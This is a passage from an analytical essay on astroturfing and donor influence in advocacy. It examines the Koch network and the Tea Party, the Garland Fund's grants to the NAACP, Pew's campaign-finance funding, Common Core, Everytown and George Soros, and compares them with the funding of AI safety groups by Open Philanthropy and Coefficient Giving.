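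|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $880,000 from Philip Morris, in private papers | Three cigarette companies, named at the end | Wal-Mart's money, amount withheld | Amounts and recipients are public |
| Sponsor's instructions | A launch plan and scripted answers | A list of uses for the members | Edelman staff wrote the blogs | Usually none on record, though grant terms can steer |
| Paid or unaware supporters | A paid spokesman | Paid recruiters, funders' names left out | Paid bloggers, uninformed shoppers | Paid staff, and sometimes unaware audiences |
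| False statements about funding | Philip Morris denied founding it | It called itself grassroots and omitted its sponsors | "Partly funded" | None in the list itself, though recipients may be vague |

Nobody has produced the most damaging kinds of evidence about Coefficient Giving's published grants, such as a plan in which Moskovitz's staff tell a group what to say or how to hide the money behind it. The closest evidence is Open Philanthropy's interest in Horizon applicants who shared its concerns, which is very different from drafting a spokesman's answers. However, no court has made AI safety donors release millions of pages of documents, so the fact that no such plan has surfaced is only moderate evidence that none exists.

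People can remain unaware of who funds a group even when its grants are public. The shoppers outside Atlanta could have learned about Wal-Mart's role from a newspaper, and a congressional aide can look up who pays for a Horizon fellow, but few people check. TASSC's 15 funders also show why Horizon's reference to its "many donors" means little without the amount each gave.

Disclosing a grant does not remove a conflict of interest. In 2017 Philip Morris International openly pledged to fund a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* treats the foundation as a continuation of the industry's efforts to manufacture doubt, because the company sells the products the foundation studies. The Anthropic shares that Moskovitz gave to a nonprofit raise a milder form of the same problem, even if Coefficient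 Giving publishes every grant.

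## The Koch network, Americans for Prosperity and the Tea Party

The Tea Party, a conservative movement named after the Boston protest of 1773 against British taxes, attracted supporters much more easily than Philip Morris, which had to pay people to recruit smokers in bars. On 15 April 2009, the day Americans' tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies across the country. Groups with very rich backers had helped to organise the rallies, and leading Democrats called the movement astroturf. The dispute is a good test of whether a movement with rich sponsors can have real members.

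### The organisations

The sponsors critics named most often were Charles and David Koch, brothers who ran Koch Industries, a conglomerate with large refining and chemicals businesses. *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) traces how their political work grew. David Koch ran for vice president as a Libertarian in 1980. The party made little headway, so the brothers turned to advocacy groups. In 1984 David Koch and the economist Richard Fink founded Citizens for a Sound Economy (CSE), which campaigned for lower taxes and less regulation.

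CSE broke up in 2004 after the Kochs fell out with its chairman, Dick Armey, a former Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives. The Kochs left to build Americans for Prosperity (AFP), while Armey launched and chaired FreedomWorks. Critics in 2009 often treated the two groups as a single Koch operation despite this split.

From 2003 the Kochs also held donor seminars twice a year. Thirteen people came to the first, and later seminars drew more than 400, who paid at least $100,000 to attend. In 2014 the guests pledged just under $300 million. One regular guest told a reporter that "most of the money comes from others". Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar (2022) argue in *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* that scholars who study billionaires one at a time miss this kind of organised giving.

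The seminars also show a weakness in counting funders, because a coalition can have hundreds of donors and still take its direction from two of them. If 200 couples gave equal amounts, the effective number of funders would be 200, far higher than any estimate for AI safety. But a small circle around the Kochs designed the strategy and ran the organisations that carried it out.

### The accusation and the denials

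Three days before the April rallies, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the New York Times that they were astroturf and pointed to Armey's FreedomWorks. On the day of the rallies, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, told a San Francisco television station that the protests were "not really a grassroots movement" and that some of America's wealthiest people were behind them. She had softened this claim by February 2010, when she told ABC that Republicans were orchestrating some of the activity and hijacking the good intentions of many other people.

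The journalist Jane Mayer made the case against the Kochs in "Covert Operations", a New Yorker article published in August 2010. She described their decades of giving to think tanks and advocacy groups, and showed AFP training Tea Party activists in Texas. Koch Industries said that neither the brothers nor their companies or foundations had given money specifically to support the tea parties. David Koch said he had never been to a Tea Party event.

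These denials may well have been true as worded. But in October 2009 David Koch had told an AFP conference that he and Charles provided the money to start AFP, which was helping Tea Party groups. Donors who pay for an organisation's staff can support the rallies those staff work on without funding each one separately. Philip Morris's prepared answer about TASSC had also been true only in a narrow sense.

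### What the sponsors contributed

The most extensive records come from the tobacco industry. *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013) uses the industry's internal documents to show that cigarette companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave Citizens for a Sound Economy (CSE) at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002, or about $440,000 a year. In the early 1990s Philip Morris paid CSE $250,000 annually to start six state chapters. It also gave CSE $400,000 for a grassroots campaign against President Clinton's health plan, which included a cigarette tax. The campaign targeted wavering Democrats on one House committee. When someone at Philip Morris asked in 1999 whether CSE was worth the money, a vice president answered that it had produced several thousand calls to Congress.

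CSE's successors, AFP and FreedomWorks, kept some of its staff and many of its arguments. According to Fallin and colleagues, both groups supplied training and materials for the earliest Tea Party events in February 2009. FreedomWorks then organised the nationwide protests in April, the protests at town hall meetings on health care in August, and a march on Washington in September.

So Krugman and Pelosi were right that professional organisers were involved. The tobacco papers give much less support to the claim that the industry created the Tea Party. The payments to CSE that the study counts ended seven years before the movement began, and someone who once worked for a tobacco company's ally may hold the same opinions without being paid to. Fallin and colleagues conclude only that the Tea Party was not "purely" grassroots, and they name many other causes, from the bank bailouts to Fox News.

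Their history also contains good evidence that money was not enough. In 1992 a public relations firm proposed a tax revolt on the theme of "The New Boston Tea Party", with petitions and costumes. In 2002 CSE set up a website called US Tea Party and invited everyone who thought taxes were too high to join. In 2007 Armey and the president of FreedomWorks again held up the Boston Tea Party as a model. The sponsors had the slogan, the money and the organisers years in advance, yet no mass movement appeared until the financial crisis and Barack Obama's election. McCarthy and Zald assumed there would be enough discontent, but discontent seems to have mattered a great deal here.

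AFP was already organized when the Tea Party protests began. By the end of 2007, it had paid directors in states with about half the country's population. By 2015, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez report, it had directors in 34 states, home to four-fifths of Americans, and almost 2.5 million activists on its contact lists. The wider Koch network had 1,200 full-time staff, about three and a half times as many as the Republican National Committee and the party's congressional campaign arm had on their main payrolls.

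AFP calls its state organisations chapters, but the same research shows that national managers appoint and remove their directors. Two-thirds of 58 people who directed AFP in its first 15 states had previously worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders. Activists don't elect AFP's leaders, provide most of its money or choose its issues. The activists on its Oregon list had no vote when AFP closed its operation there in 2013, after six years with a paid director.

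Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez think the Koch network works more like a political party than like a corporate front group, as it is usually described. In their account, it has its own ideas, staff and voter data, and it pulls the Republican Party to the right by training people and exchanging them with the party. This description fits the evidence better, since the Kochs' role in AFP was widely known by 2010. But AFP did not have to publish the names of its other donors, and it defended that secrecy up to the Supreme Court, where it won Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta in 2021.

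### The people who turned up

AFP's contact list doesn't show whether the Tea Party had real members, because getting onto a list takes almost no effort. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist who also co-wrote the research on AFP, and Vanessa Williamson, then a doctoral student, investigated by attending local meetings in New England, Virginia and Arizona and interviewing activists, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Portrait of the Tea Party* (2012). Skocpol said their research was new because they "actually sat down and talked to Tea Party people".

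Skocpol and Williamson's *Making Sense of the Tea Party* describes the typical supporter as a white, middle-class person over 45, better off and better educated than average, who had been conservative long before 2009. Such people had votes, spare time and opinions of their own. Activists built hundreds of local groups over the next two years, according to the summary of the resulting book, *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Skocpol 2011).

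The Tea Party movement began with a few people protesting against Obama's economic plans within weeks of his inauguration. On 19 February 2009, the television commentator Rick Santelli called for a "Chicago Tea Party" during an angry broadcast about mortgage relief. Williamson told Catalyst (2017) that the first protests often drew only a few dozen people. Many local groups began when would-be organisers met for the first time at a rally. The organisers of an astroturf campaign, by contrast, usually have a plan and an office before they look for people to represent it in public.

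Harvard Gazette's *Your grandparents' Tea Party* (2012) reports that the researchers credited the movement's success to grassroots activism, money from wealthy advocacy groups, and publicity from right-leaning broadcasters. Interviews are good evidence that the activists were sincere, but they can't establish how many activists there would have been without the money and the television coverage, because every group had both as it grew.

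### What the rain showed

The weather on 15 April 2009 made it possible to measure how much the size of the rallies affected voting the next year. Simply comparing counties with large and small rallies would not isolate that effect. Counties with large rallies would probably vote more Republican, but they might have done so anyway, since conservative places produce both conservative crowds and conservative votes.

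Rain avoids this problem because it keeps people at home whatever their politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rallies with 2,170 that had less. Wet places may differ politically from dry ones, so they also controlled for each county's usual chance of rain in April, region, population, income, racial makeup and past votes. Among otherwise similar counties, which ones got rain was then close to random. They also checked that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008.

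| Outcome | Average | Difference in dry places |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters, April 2009 | 0.16% of residents | +0.082 points |
| Protesters, April 2010 | 0.070% of residents | +0.065 points |
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | 0.058% of residents | +0.0077 points |
| Strong supporters of the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12% of people surveyed | +5.7 points |
| Republican votes for the House, 2010 | 15% of residents | +1.04 points |

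Rain cut attendance at the 2009 Tea Party rallies by about half. A year later, counties that had stayed dry had about twice as many protesters as those where it had rained. More of their residents also voted Republican in the 2010 midterm elections, while Democratic votes hardly changed. Members of Congress from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored.

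Dividing the extra votes by the extra protesters gives the effect of each protester:

1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7 Republican votes

The published estimate, calculated from unrounded figures, is 12.6 extra Republican votes per protester, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 4 to 21. Madestam and colleagues estimate 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes nationwide, or about seven per protester, so the exact figure is unreliable.

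The division also assumes that rain affected later events only by reducing the crowd. The researchers note that it may also have made the rallies less enjoyable and less newsworthy. Local newspapers in rainy areas published fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If poor coverage cost the movement support, the calculation wrongly counts that loss as an effect of the smaller crowd. The difference between wet and dry places is convincing and doesn't depend on this assumption. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, no other date produced a combined effect as large.

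This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the rallies were merely staged. National sponsors and cable television were active in both rainy and dry counties, so the difference between them must have come largely from people meeting, talking and deciding to carry on. Sponsors could pay for stages and mailing lists, but evidently couldn't make up for low turnout that way.

The study is less helpful on whether the crowd was independent. It has no group of counties without sponsors, so it can't show what would have happened if FreedomWorks had not been involved. It also measures only people who would go to a rally in sunshine but not in rain, who were presumably not the most committed. Some of them became organisers because they had attended, so part of the Tea Party's independent constituency may have formed at events that a funder helped to stage.

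### Where the members and the sponsors parted

When a sponsor and its supporters agree, it is hard to tell who is leading whom, since donors can seek out people who already agree with them. Their disagreements are better evidence, because supporters who keep a view their sponsor opposes can't have got it from the sponsor.

| Issue | Tea Party supporters | Koch organisations and FreedomWorks |
|---|---|---|
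| Taxes and business regulation | Against | Against |
| Illegal immigration | Wanted harsh government action | AFP avoided the subject; the Koch network later backed legal status for people brought to the country as children |
| Medicare | Wanted to preserve it | Opposed government-run health care |
| Smoke-free laws | Mostly in favour | Campaigned against them |
| Donald Trump in 2016 | Many voted for him | Charles Koch declined to endorse him |

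Immigration is the most famous disagreement, but the sponsors could tolerate it fairly easily because AFP kept to economic issues and worked alongside groups that wanted restrictions. Medicare and smoking are better tests because the organisations cared about both. In a 2011 survey that Fallin and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of people who identified with the Tea Party favoured smoke-free laws in states that had none, compared with 75 per cent of the movement's opponents. In states that already had such laws, the figures were 77 and 87 per cent. Years of campaigning by AFP and FreedomWorks had not persuaded most Tea Party supporters to oppose smoke-free laws.

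Although supporters were independent, they did not control the organisations. AFP and FreedomWorks credited their grassroots members with defeating a smoke-free bill in North Carolina in 2007. A legislator who heard from those members might have thought that conservative voters generally opposed such laws, but the later survey suggests that most did not. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez note that most Republicans wanted to maintain or increase Social Security and Medicare, while their party's leaders endorsed a budget that cut social programmes. The divergence test thus supports the members but counts against the organisations' claim to speak for them.

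Trump's rise suggests that the Kochs could not direct the voters whom AFP mobilised, since they would surely have directed them towards another candidate. Trump promised to protect Social Security and Medicare and to deport illegal immigrants, which was much closer to what Skocpol and Williamson had heard at local meetings than to anything on AFP's website. He also mocked Republican candidates as puppets for attending a Koch seminar. The network sat out the 2016 presidential race, and in 2018 Trump called the brothers "a total joke in real Republican circles".

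The network's staff could take the skills and contacts the Kochs had paid for to a candidate the Kochs disliked. Corey Lewandowski, who managed Trump's campaign until June 2016, had been AFP's director in New Hampshire. The political scientist Henry Farrell, interviewing Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez that year, observed that people with Koch connections kept turning up in rival Republican campaigns.

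FreedomWorks closed in May 2024. Its president, Adam Brandon, told Politico that its libertarian leaders and its increasingly populist supporters had grown too far apart. A front group would not have this problem, because it has no supporters to disagree with its leaders. AFP, which had more money, survived. Its political arm backed Nikki Haley for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, but Republican voters chose Trump by a wide margin.

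In Trump's second term the network has supported his tax cuts but opposed his tariffs. In January 2025 AFP announced a $20 million campaign to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and Congress extended them that July. In April 2025 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that has received Koch money, sued to overturn tariffs on Chinese goods. David Koch died in 2019, but Charles Koch's organisations still argue for roughly what CSE wanted in 1984, although many of the voters they once helped to mobilise now support Trump.

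### Whether the label fitted, and whether it hurt

The astroturf label fit some Tea Party organisations but not the people who took part. National groups with rich donors, most of whom the public could not identify, planned events, trained activists and chose the message. Pelosi first said the movement itself was not really grassroots, but the local meetings, the effect of rain on the rallies and the quarrel over Trump all count against that. Her later claim that professionals were exploiting people with sincere complaints was much closer to the truth.

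The mistake came from using one word for both AFP and a few dozen retired people meeting in a Virginia library or church hall. There was good evidence that AFP's headquarters controlled its state directors, but it had no bearing on whether the people at a local meeting meant what they said. Critics of AI safety make a similar mistake when they describe a think tank funded by one donor and a group of unpaid protesters as parts of the same operation.

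There is little sign that the accusation damaged the movement. Republicans gained 63 House seats in November 2010, after 19 months in which prominent Democrats had called the Tea Party fake. Attendance at the tax day rallies fell by more than half between 2009 and 2010, but by then activists were putting their effort into local groups and fundraising, and one told Skocpol and Williamson that further rallies seemed "anticlimactic". AFP kept growing after Mayer's article. There is no way to know how the election would have gone without the accusation, which may have lost the movement some votes that its other advantages made up for.

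People who have met a Tea Party activist in their neighborhood are also hard to convince that the activists are fake. Because the effects of the rallies were so local, Madestam and colleagues think much of the persuasion happened through personal contact within small groups. An accusation of astroturfing would therefore have been least believable where the movement was strongest.

The publicity affected the Kochs more than the activists. According to Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, the brothers became reluctant celebrities when journalists exposed their role, then began giving regular interviews and letting selected reporters into parts of the seminars, though the guest list stayed secret.

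## Whether a dominant funder changes what advocates ask for

A coalition can name its donor and mean everything it says, and still ask for something different from what it would have asked for with other funding. People who run an advocacy group have salaries to pay and grants to renew, so they have more reason than unpaid supporters to care what a donor wants. Tea Party supporters, who weren't paid by the Koch organisations, kept their own opinions about Medicare and smoking bans regardless of what those organisations thought.

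### How money moves an agenda

A donor can change a coalition's demands without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten groups employ ten advocates each. Five groups want the government to license AI developers, and five want it to halt AI development. A donor who prefers licensing pays the first five to grow to 50 advocates each. Now 250 of the 300 paid advocates support licensing, or 83 per cent, up from half, and a legislator will probably hear far more about licensing.

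Grants also change how a group works, because foundations expect budgets, reports and permanent staff. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg's research on abortion rights groups. Professional staff helped these groups survive hard times and work in coalitions, but also moved them towards more conventional tactics. *Maintaining Local Autonomy in the US EJM*, Karageorge's paper on environmental justice groups, cites similar evidence that foundation and business money moves environmental organisations towards lobbying, lawsuits and research. This shift may suit a group that wants to win a lawsuit but not one whose strength is street protest.

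Self-censorship, which a funder doesn't have to request, is the hardest effect to detect because a criticism that nobody writes leaves no record. In 2011, the education researcher Frederick Hess told the New York Times that researchers showed "exquisite carefulness" about anything that could reflect badly on a foundation. His employer, the American Enterprise Institute, had taken money from the Gates Foundation.

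Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins, whom Karageorge quotes, describe a process they call channelling. Citizens organise against a threat, and foundations take an interest. The foundations attach conditions to their funding that lead groups to take up issues or activities they would not otherwise have chosen. The foundations' priorities then influence which groups look legitimate.

### Taming movements or backing moderates

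In 1977 Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions by causing disruption, and that formal organisations reduce that disruption. If they were right, a donor who pays for offices and staff can weaken a movement while trying to help it. A competing explanation is that donors arrive after a movement has started and support moderate groups that would have grown anyway.

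In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these ideas on the civil rights movement by combining newspaper data on protests with funding records. According to *Organizational Issues*, they found that Black protest rose before outside money did, so foundations hadn't started the movement. Most of the money went to moderate organisations, and it declined after 1973, when disruption had died down. But some donors knowingly supported militants, apparently to help them, and the money didn't seem to distract the movement from the more radical Black Power agenda.

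Jenkins and Eckert still concluded that funding had channelled organisations in a moderate direction, so their study supports neither account completely. It also can't establish how much the moderates would have grown without grants. Most donors wouldn't support radical groups, but Herbert Haines found in a 1984 study that those groups' militancy had increased funding for moderate ones, which contributed to the moderates' growth.

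The Ford Foundation's grants followed the same pattern. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that the foundation's largest civil rights grants between 1965 and 1970 went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). A Ford officer contrasted "constructive" programmes with "the man in the street". *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) found that from 1961 to 2000 foundations favoured older environmental groups that held mainstream views and avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients.

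Groups funded by foundations may have avoided protest because the foundations chose groups that already did, or because the groups gave it up to get grants. Historians can sometimes tell which happened if the funder and the recipient both kept their letters.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In 1920 Charles Garland, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and give it away. The result was the American Fund for Public Service, founded in 1922 and usually called the Garland Fund. Its most famous grant helped start the NAACP's lawsuits against segregated schools.

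In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that this grant was a case of "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence a civil rights organisation's decisions. She counted how often the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 mentioned lynching and mob violence, labour, education and voting. Lynching and mob violence were mentioned most often every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

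The Fund's early grants had gone to the NAACP's existing work. In 1922 and 1923 it gave $2,500 and then $865.50 to publicise a federal anti-lynching bill. Garland had told Baldwin not to use conditions to control the groups that received money. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, sent the board five recommendations, with work against lynching first and fairer funding for Black schools last.

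In May 1929 the Fund stopped taking applications and began designing its own projects. A committee that included Johnson proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights, mostly through lawsuits. The proposal included $10,000 for work against lynching, its smallest item. By May 1930 the committee had cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, with nothing for work against lynching. The board approved the reduced plan by six votes to five.

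Letters from that spring are Francis's best evidence. Morris Ernst, the Garland Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long over the proposal. White asked Ernst to say specifically what he wanted, and eventually sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding, "I have no pride of authorship". The NAACP was short of money. Before the Fund's support, no foundation had backed it and nobody had given it $1,000 or more.

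The legal historian John Fabian Witt once argued the reverse, that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, now thinks neither side captured the other and calls the result "mutual remaking". He points out that the Fund's directors disagreed. Communists and their allies on the board, including Baldwin, opposed the grant because they wanted to support Communist-backed groups instead, but they lost to the NAACP's allies by one vote.

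Garland himself had little to do with any of this. Witt (2022) reports in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that he objected to the NAACP grants as insufficiently radical. If the Fund did steer the NAACP, its directors were responsible.

The Wall Street crash then wiped out much of the money, and the NAACP received barely $30,000. In 1934 its own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that the $10,000 available was too little to fight segregation in both schools and transport, so he concentrated on schools. The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in Brown v. Board of Education in 1954.

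The letters are convincing evidence that White wrote the proposal Ernst wanted in 1930, but much weaker evidence that the grant explains the NAACP's work over the next 24 years. The NAACP kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law through the 1930s, and it continued the schools campaign long after the Fund's money had gone. But once an organisation has hired lawyers and chosen its cases, it has its own reasons to carry on. Francis argues that funders have most influence when an organisation is young or nearly broke, so a small sum at the right moment could have set the direction.

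She also rejects the view that the NAACP simply made a sensible choice about where to find money. She thinks this view ignores how hard it was for Black leaders in 1930 to refuse white funders openly. White's delays and Johnson's list of priorities may have been as much resistance as they could risk.

### Pew and campaign finance reform

The McCain–Feingold Act of 2002 banned unlimited "soft money" donations to America's national political parties. Foundations had spent years paying for the case for such a law. According to the Washington Times' *Propaganda And The Money Trail* (2005), the Pew Charitable Trusts gave about $40 million from 1994 to 2004, and seven other foundations gave $83 million between them. The largest of the seven it lists are the Carnegie Corporation ($14 million), the Joyce Foundation ($13.5 million) and George Soros's Open Society Institute ($12.6 million).

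Philanthropy Roundtable's *Tussling Over Campaign Finance* says eight foundations supplied 88 per cent of the money, which implies a total of about $140 million. If the four foundations whose figures are not given here contributed equal amounts, and the other 12 per cent came from many small donors, the effective number of funders was about 7.5. That is around three to four times the estimates for AI safety. Even so, a Pew official seemed to describe a single plan.

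Sean Treglia, who had run Pew's grants on campaign finance reform, spoke about them at the University of Southern California in March 2004. He said the idea was "to create an impression that a mass movement was afoot". Reason's *Fund as I Say, Not as I Fund* quotes him explaining that he had kept Pew in the background because "if Congress thought this was a Pew effort, it'd be worthless". According to the blog post *The Campaign Finance Conspiracy*, the journalist Ryan Sager found a video of the talk and reported it in the New York Post a year later, calling campaign finance reform "an immense scam".

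Pew denied hiding its support. In *Philanthropy and Blogs Can Be a Dangerous Mix*, a letter published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Treglia said that bloggers had taken edited remarks out of context, and he apologised for the impression the remarks had left. Sager replied in *Foundations and Blogs* that Treglia hadn't identified any factual errors in the article.

Treglia had also said that he always encouraged grantees never to mention Pew. The Center for Public Integrity, one of the grantees, checked its archives and replied that it had named Pew whenever Pew paid for its work. Both statements could be true, since a grantee can ignore advice. A campaign finance lawyer quoted in *Pew Denies “Campaign Finance Conspiracy”* doubted that Congress had ever believed there was a popular groundswell, which would mean Treglia had exaggerated his success.

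Treglia's words are good evidence of what he was trying to do, but the grantee's archives show that Pew's name was not a secret. Two of the foundations also wrote openly about their part. Carnegie Corporation of New York devoted a newsletter to it, *Building the Campaign Finance Reform Infrastructure* (2004), and Pew ran an article in its own magazine. Both appeared before Sager's story but after the law had passed, when Congress no longer needed persuading.

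Pew Charitable Trusts' magazine article *Juice Worth the Squeeze* (2004) is the better evidence about whether funders steered advocates. It describes a "fractious reform community" that had made no progress since the mid-1980s. After the 1996 election, reformers concentrated on a few problems and on proposals that could win votes from both parties and survive in court. The article credits Pew and its allies with a "pivotal role" in nurturing these efforts. The foundations didn't invent the cause, since Senators John McCain and Russ Feingold had introduced their first bill in 1995, but they do seem to have helped decide which version of it got funded. A reformer who wanted public funding for all campaigns would have found the new agenda narrow.

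### Common Core and Moms Demand Action

The Common Core was a set of shared standards for what American schoolchildren should learn in English and mathematics. In the summer of 2008 Gene Wilhoit, who ran an association of state education chiefs, and David Coleman, who later helped write the standards, asked Bill and Melinda Gates for support. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the Gates Foundation went on to spend more than $200 million on the project. The foundation paid for work on the standards and gave money to groups that rarely agreed, including both national teachers' unions and the US Chamber of Commerce. By 2012, 45 states had adopted the standards.

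A state legislator who consulted a union, a business lobby and a think tank could have heard from three Gates grantees. That doesn't mean the foundation bought their opinions. State officials had wanted common standards before they went to the foundation, and a $4.35 billion federal grant competition that favoured such standards gave states a separate reason to adopt them.

One grantee, the American Federation of Teachers, also disagreed with the foundation in public. In April 2013 its president, Randi Weingarten, asked states to delay penalties based on the new tests. The Gates Foundation itself called for a two-year delay in June 2014. The union seems to have taken this position before its funder did, though a union with well over a million members can disagree with a foundation more easily than a think tank can.

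Moms Demand Action, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, had supporters before the billionaire Michael Bloomberg began funding it. Shannon Watts started it as a Facebook page in December 2012, the day after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A year later it merged with Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which Bloomberg had co-founded and largely paid for. In April 2014 he pledged $50 million to the combined organisation, Everytown for Gun Safety.

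One of the mothers' first demands was a ban on assault weapons. ProPublica reported that they had stopped actively pushing for it by September 2014, and Watts said they were concentrating on measures that would save the most lives. The Senate had rejected a ban by 60 votes to 40 in April 2013, months before the merger. On the same day, a proposal for wider background checks got 54 votes, six short of what it needed. Although the timing of the mothers' shift suggests that Bloomberg steered it, any campaign might have changed priorities after those votes. Everytown also supported the assault weapons ban that the House passed in 2022, which suggests that the earlier retreat had more to do with Congress than with Bloomberg.

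### The limits on Open Philanthropy's grants

Many of the complaints that Open Philanthropy steered AI safety came from people inside the field. In 2024 the head of a non-profit that could no longer get its funding said Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". The critic blamed Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party and thought the effect could be large, because any funded group that worked with Republicans might lose its whole budget. The critic admitted to speculating about how the funding decisions were made.

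Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, confirmed part of this in public. He wrote that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the limits fuzzy, said they might change, and denied that they came close to excluding everything right of centre. He said Good Ventures paid for plenty of work with Republicans, and gave the Horizon fellows as an example. When groups fell outside the limits, Open Philanthropy regularly recommended them to other donors.

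The critic replied that other donors were little help, because about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said that figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share could be much lower in AI policy.

Both men's main points could be true at once.

A vague limit can put off more applicants than a clear one, because those who don't know where it lies will stay well away from it. Muehlhauser may have found few good conservative groups in years of searching partly because conservatives expected a refusal.

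The evidence about groups that want to pause AI is thinner. A second critic said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers bluntly to policymakers because it thought the messengers were too inexperienced. This critic also doubted that people close to Open Philanthropy would have produced the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but the center had received its $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy by then.

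The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a better example for the critics. Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million in 2020. The institute now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and by 2024 it reportedly could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. The same was reportedly true of several organisations that had never asked for a halt, so the institute's position may not have been the reason.

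Muehlhauser's opinions make it unlikely that he avoided such groups because he thought the danger was small. In 2025 he wrote that he had believed since 2010 that superintelligence, if built under anything like current conditions, would probably kill or disempower everyone. He wanted people with even stronger views to argue for them "loudly and repeatedly". But he also thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. A funder who believes that will mostly pay for quiet policy work, and campaigners for a pause will have to find other funders.

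Finding other funders could be hard. Two respected research groups, ARC and METR, had been trying to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. According to the non-profit head who had complained about politics, a large share of the other donors' money therefore went to them, which left less for the groups that Open Philanthropy turned down.

Critics also suspected grantees of withholding criticism. Muehlhauser responded with a list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies. The list mistakenly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, but the other examples are evidence against a general ban on such criticism. They are less informative about whether grantees felt free to criticise Moskovitz.

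### Telling steering from selection

Open Philanthropy's published grant records list the recipient, amount and date of each grant, so anyone can work out which groups grew on its money. The records leave out the applications it refused, the applications groups never wrote and any comments it made on drafts. They can also miss grants that other donors made on its advice.

To judge whether a funder changed what a group asks for, it helps to start with what the group wanted before its first grant. Johnson's 1924 list is valuable because it records the NAACP leader's priorities before the Fund began designing projects. Several leading figures in AI safety were worried about extinction years before Open Philanthropy paid for work on it, and nobody has published a letter like White's from one of its grantees. On present evidence, selection probably explains more of the agreement between donor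 and grantees than steering does. Selection alone can still change what legislators hear, as it did in the example of the ten groups.

Researchers can also test a donor's influence by looking at what grantees ask for after the donor's opinion changes. If Moskovitz's grantees now take up his November 2026 call for a slowdown, they may be following him, or they may be reacting to the same events he did, such as the July breach at Hugging Face. To tell which, researchers would have to compare them with similar groups that have other donors. Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes in 2024 allows a similar comparison.

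The most convincing study would follow groups that only just won a grant and groups that only just missed one. Suppose there were 20 of each, and all 40 wanted a pause when they applied. If 12 of the winners and four of the losers had dropped that demand three years later, the difference of 40 percentage points would be strong evidence of steering. If four of each had dropped it, the grants probably hadn't changed anyone's position, though the winners would have more staff to argue for it. The researchers would need Coefficient Giving to share the refused applications and the scores that staff gave them.

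## George Soros and the turn from criticism to conspiracy theory

George Soros, a hedge fund manager born in Budapest in 1930, has given more than $32 billion to the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropies he founded. Some criticism of how he uses his money is accurate, but politicians and broadcasters in several countries have also spread a conspiracy theory that he secretly directs protests, migration and governments. Accusations against AI safety donors could also turn into conspiracy theories, and the Soros case is the best-documented example of that change.

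### What is true about Soros's money

Soros's aims are openly political, and conservatives who complain that he pays for causes they oppose are right. He took the phrase "open society" from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it for societies where people are free to criticise and replace their rulers. His foundations became one of the world's largest funders of human rights groups, and *George Soros' philanthropy looks for new ideas* (Beaty, 2025) describes a newer focus on economic inequality. In the United States, the foundations put at least $220 million into what they called a pro-democracy alliance. In May 2026 they pledged another $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security (Beaty, 2026, *We will not be intimidated into silence*).

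The criticism that is easiest to check concerns Soros's spending on elections for American prosecutors. Elections for district attorney usually attract little money, so one large donation can have a large effect. Politico reported in August 2016 that Soros had put more than $3 million into seven local races, through committees with names like "Safety and Justice". Public filings named him as the donor, but voters who saw only the committee's name on an advertisement would not have known that he funded it.

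Soros defended this spending in the Wall Street Journal in 2022 and wrote that he had "no intention of stopping". The spending appears to have continued. Roberts and Schmad (2026), in *Soros network rebuilds progressive prosecutor push after string of election losses*, traced $1.7 million from Democracy PAC, the Soros family's super PAC, to a committee that backs progressive prosecutors.

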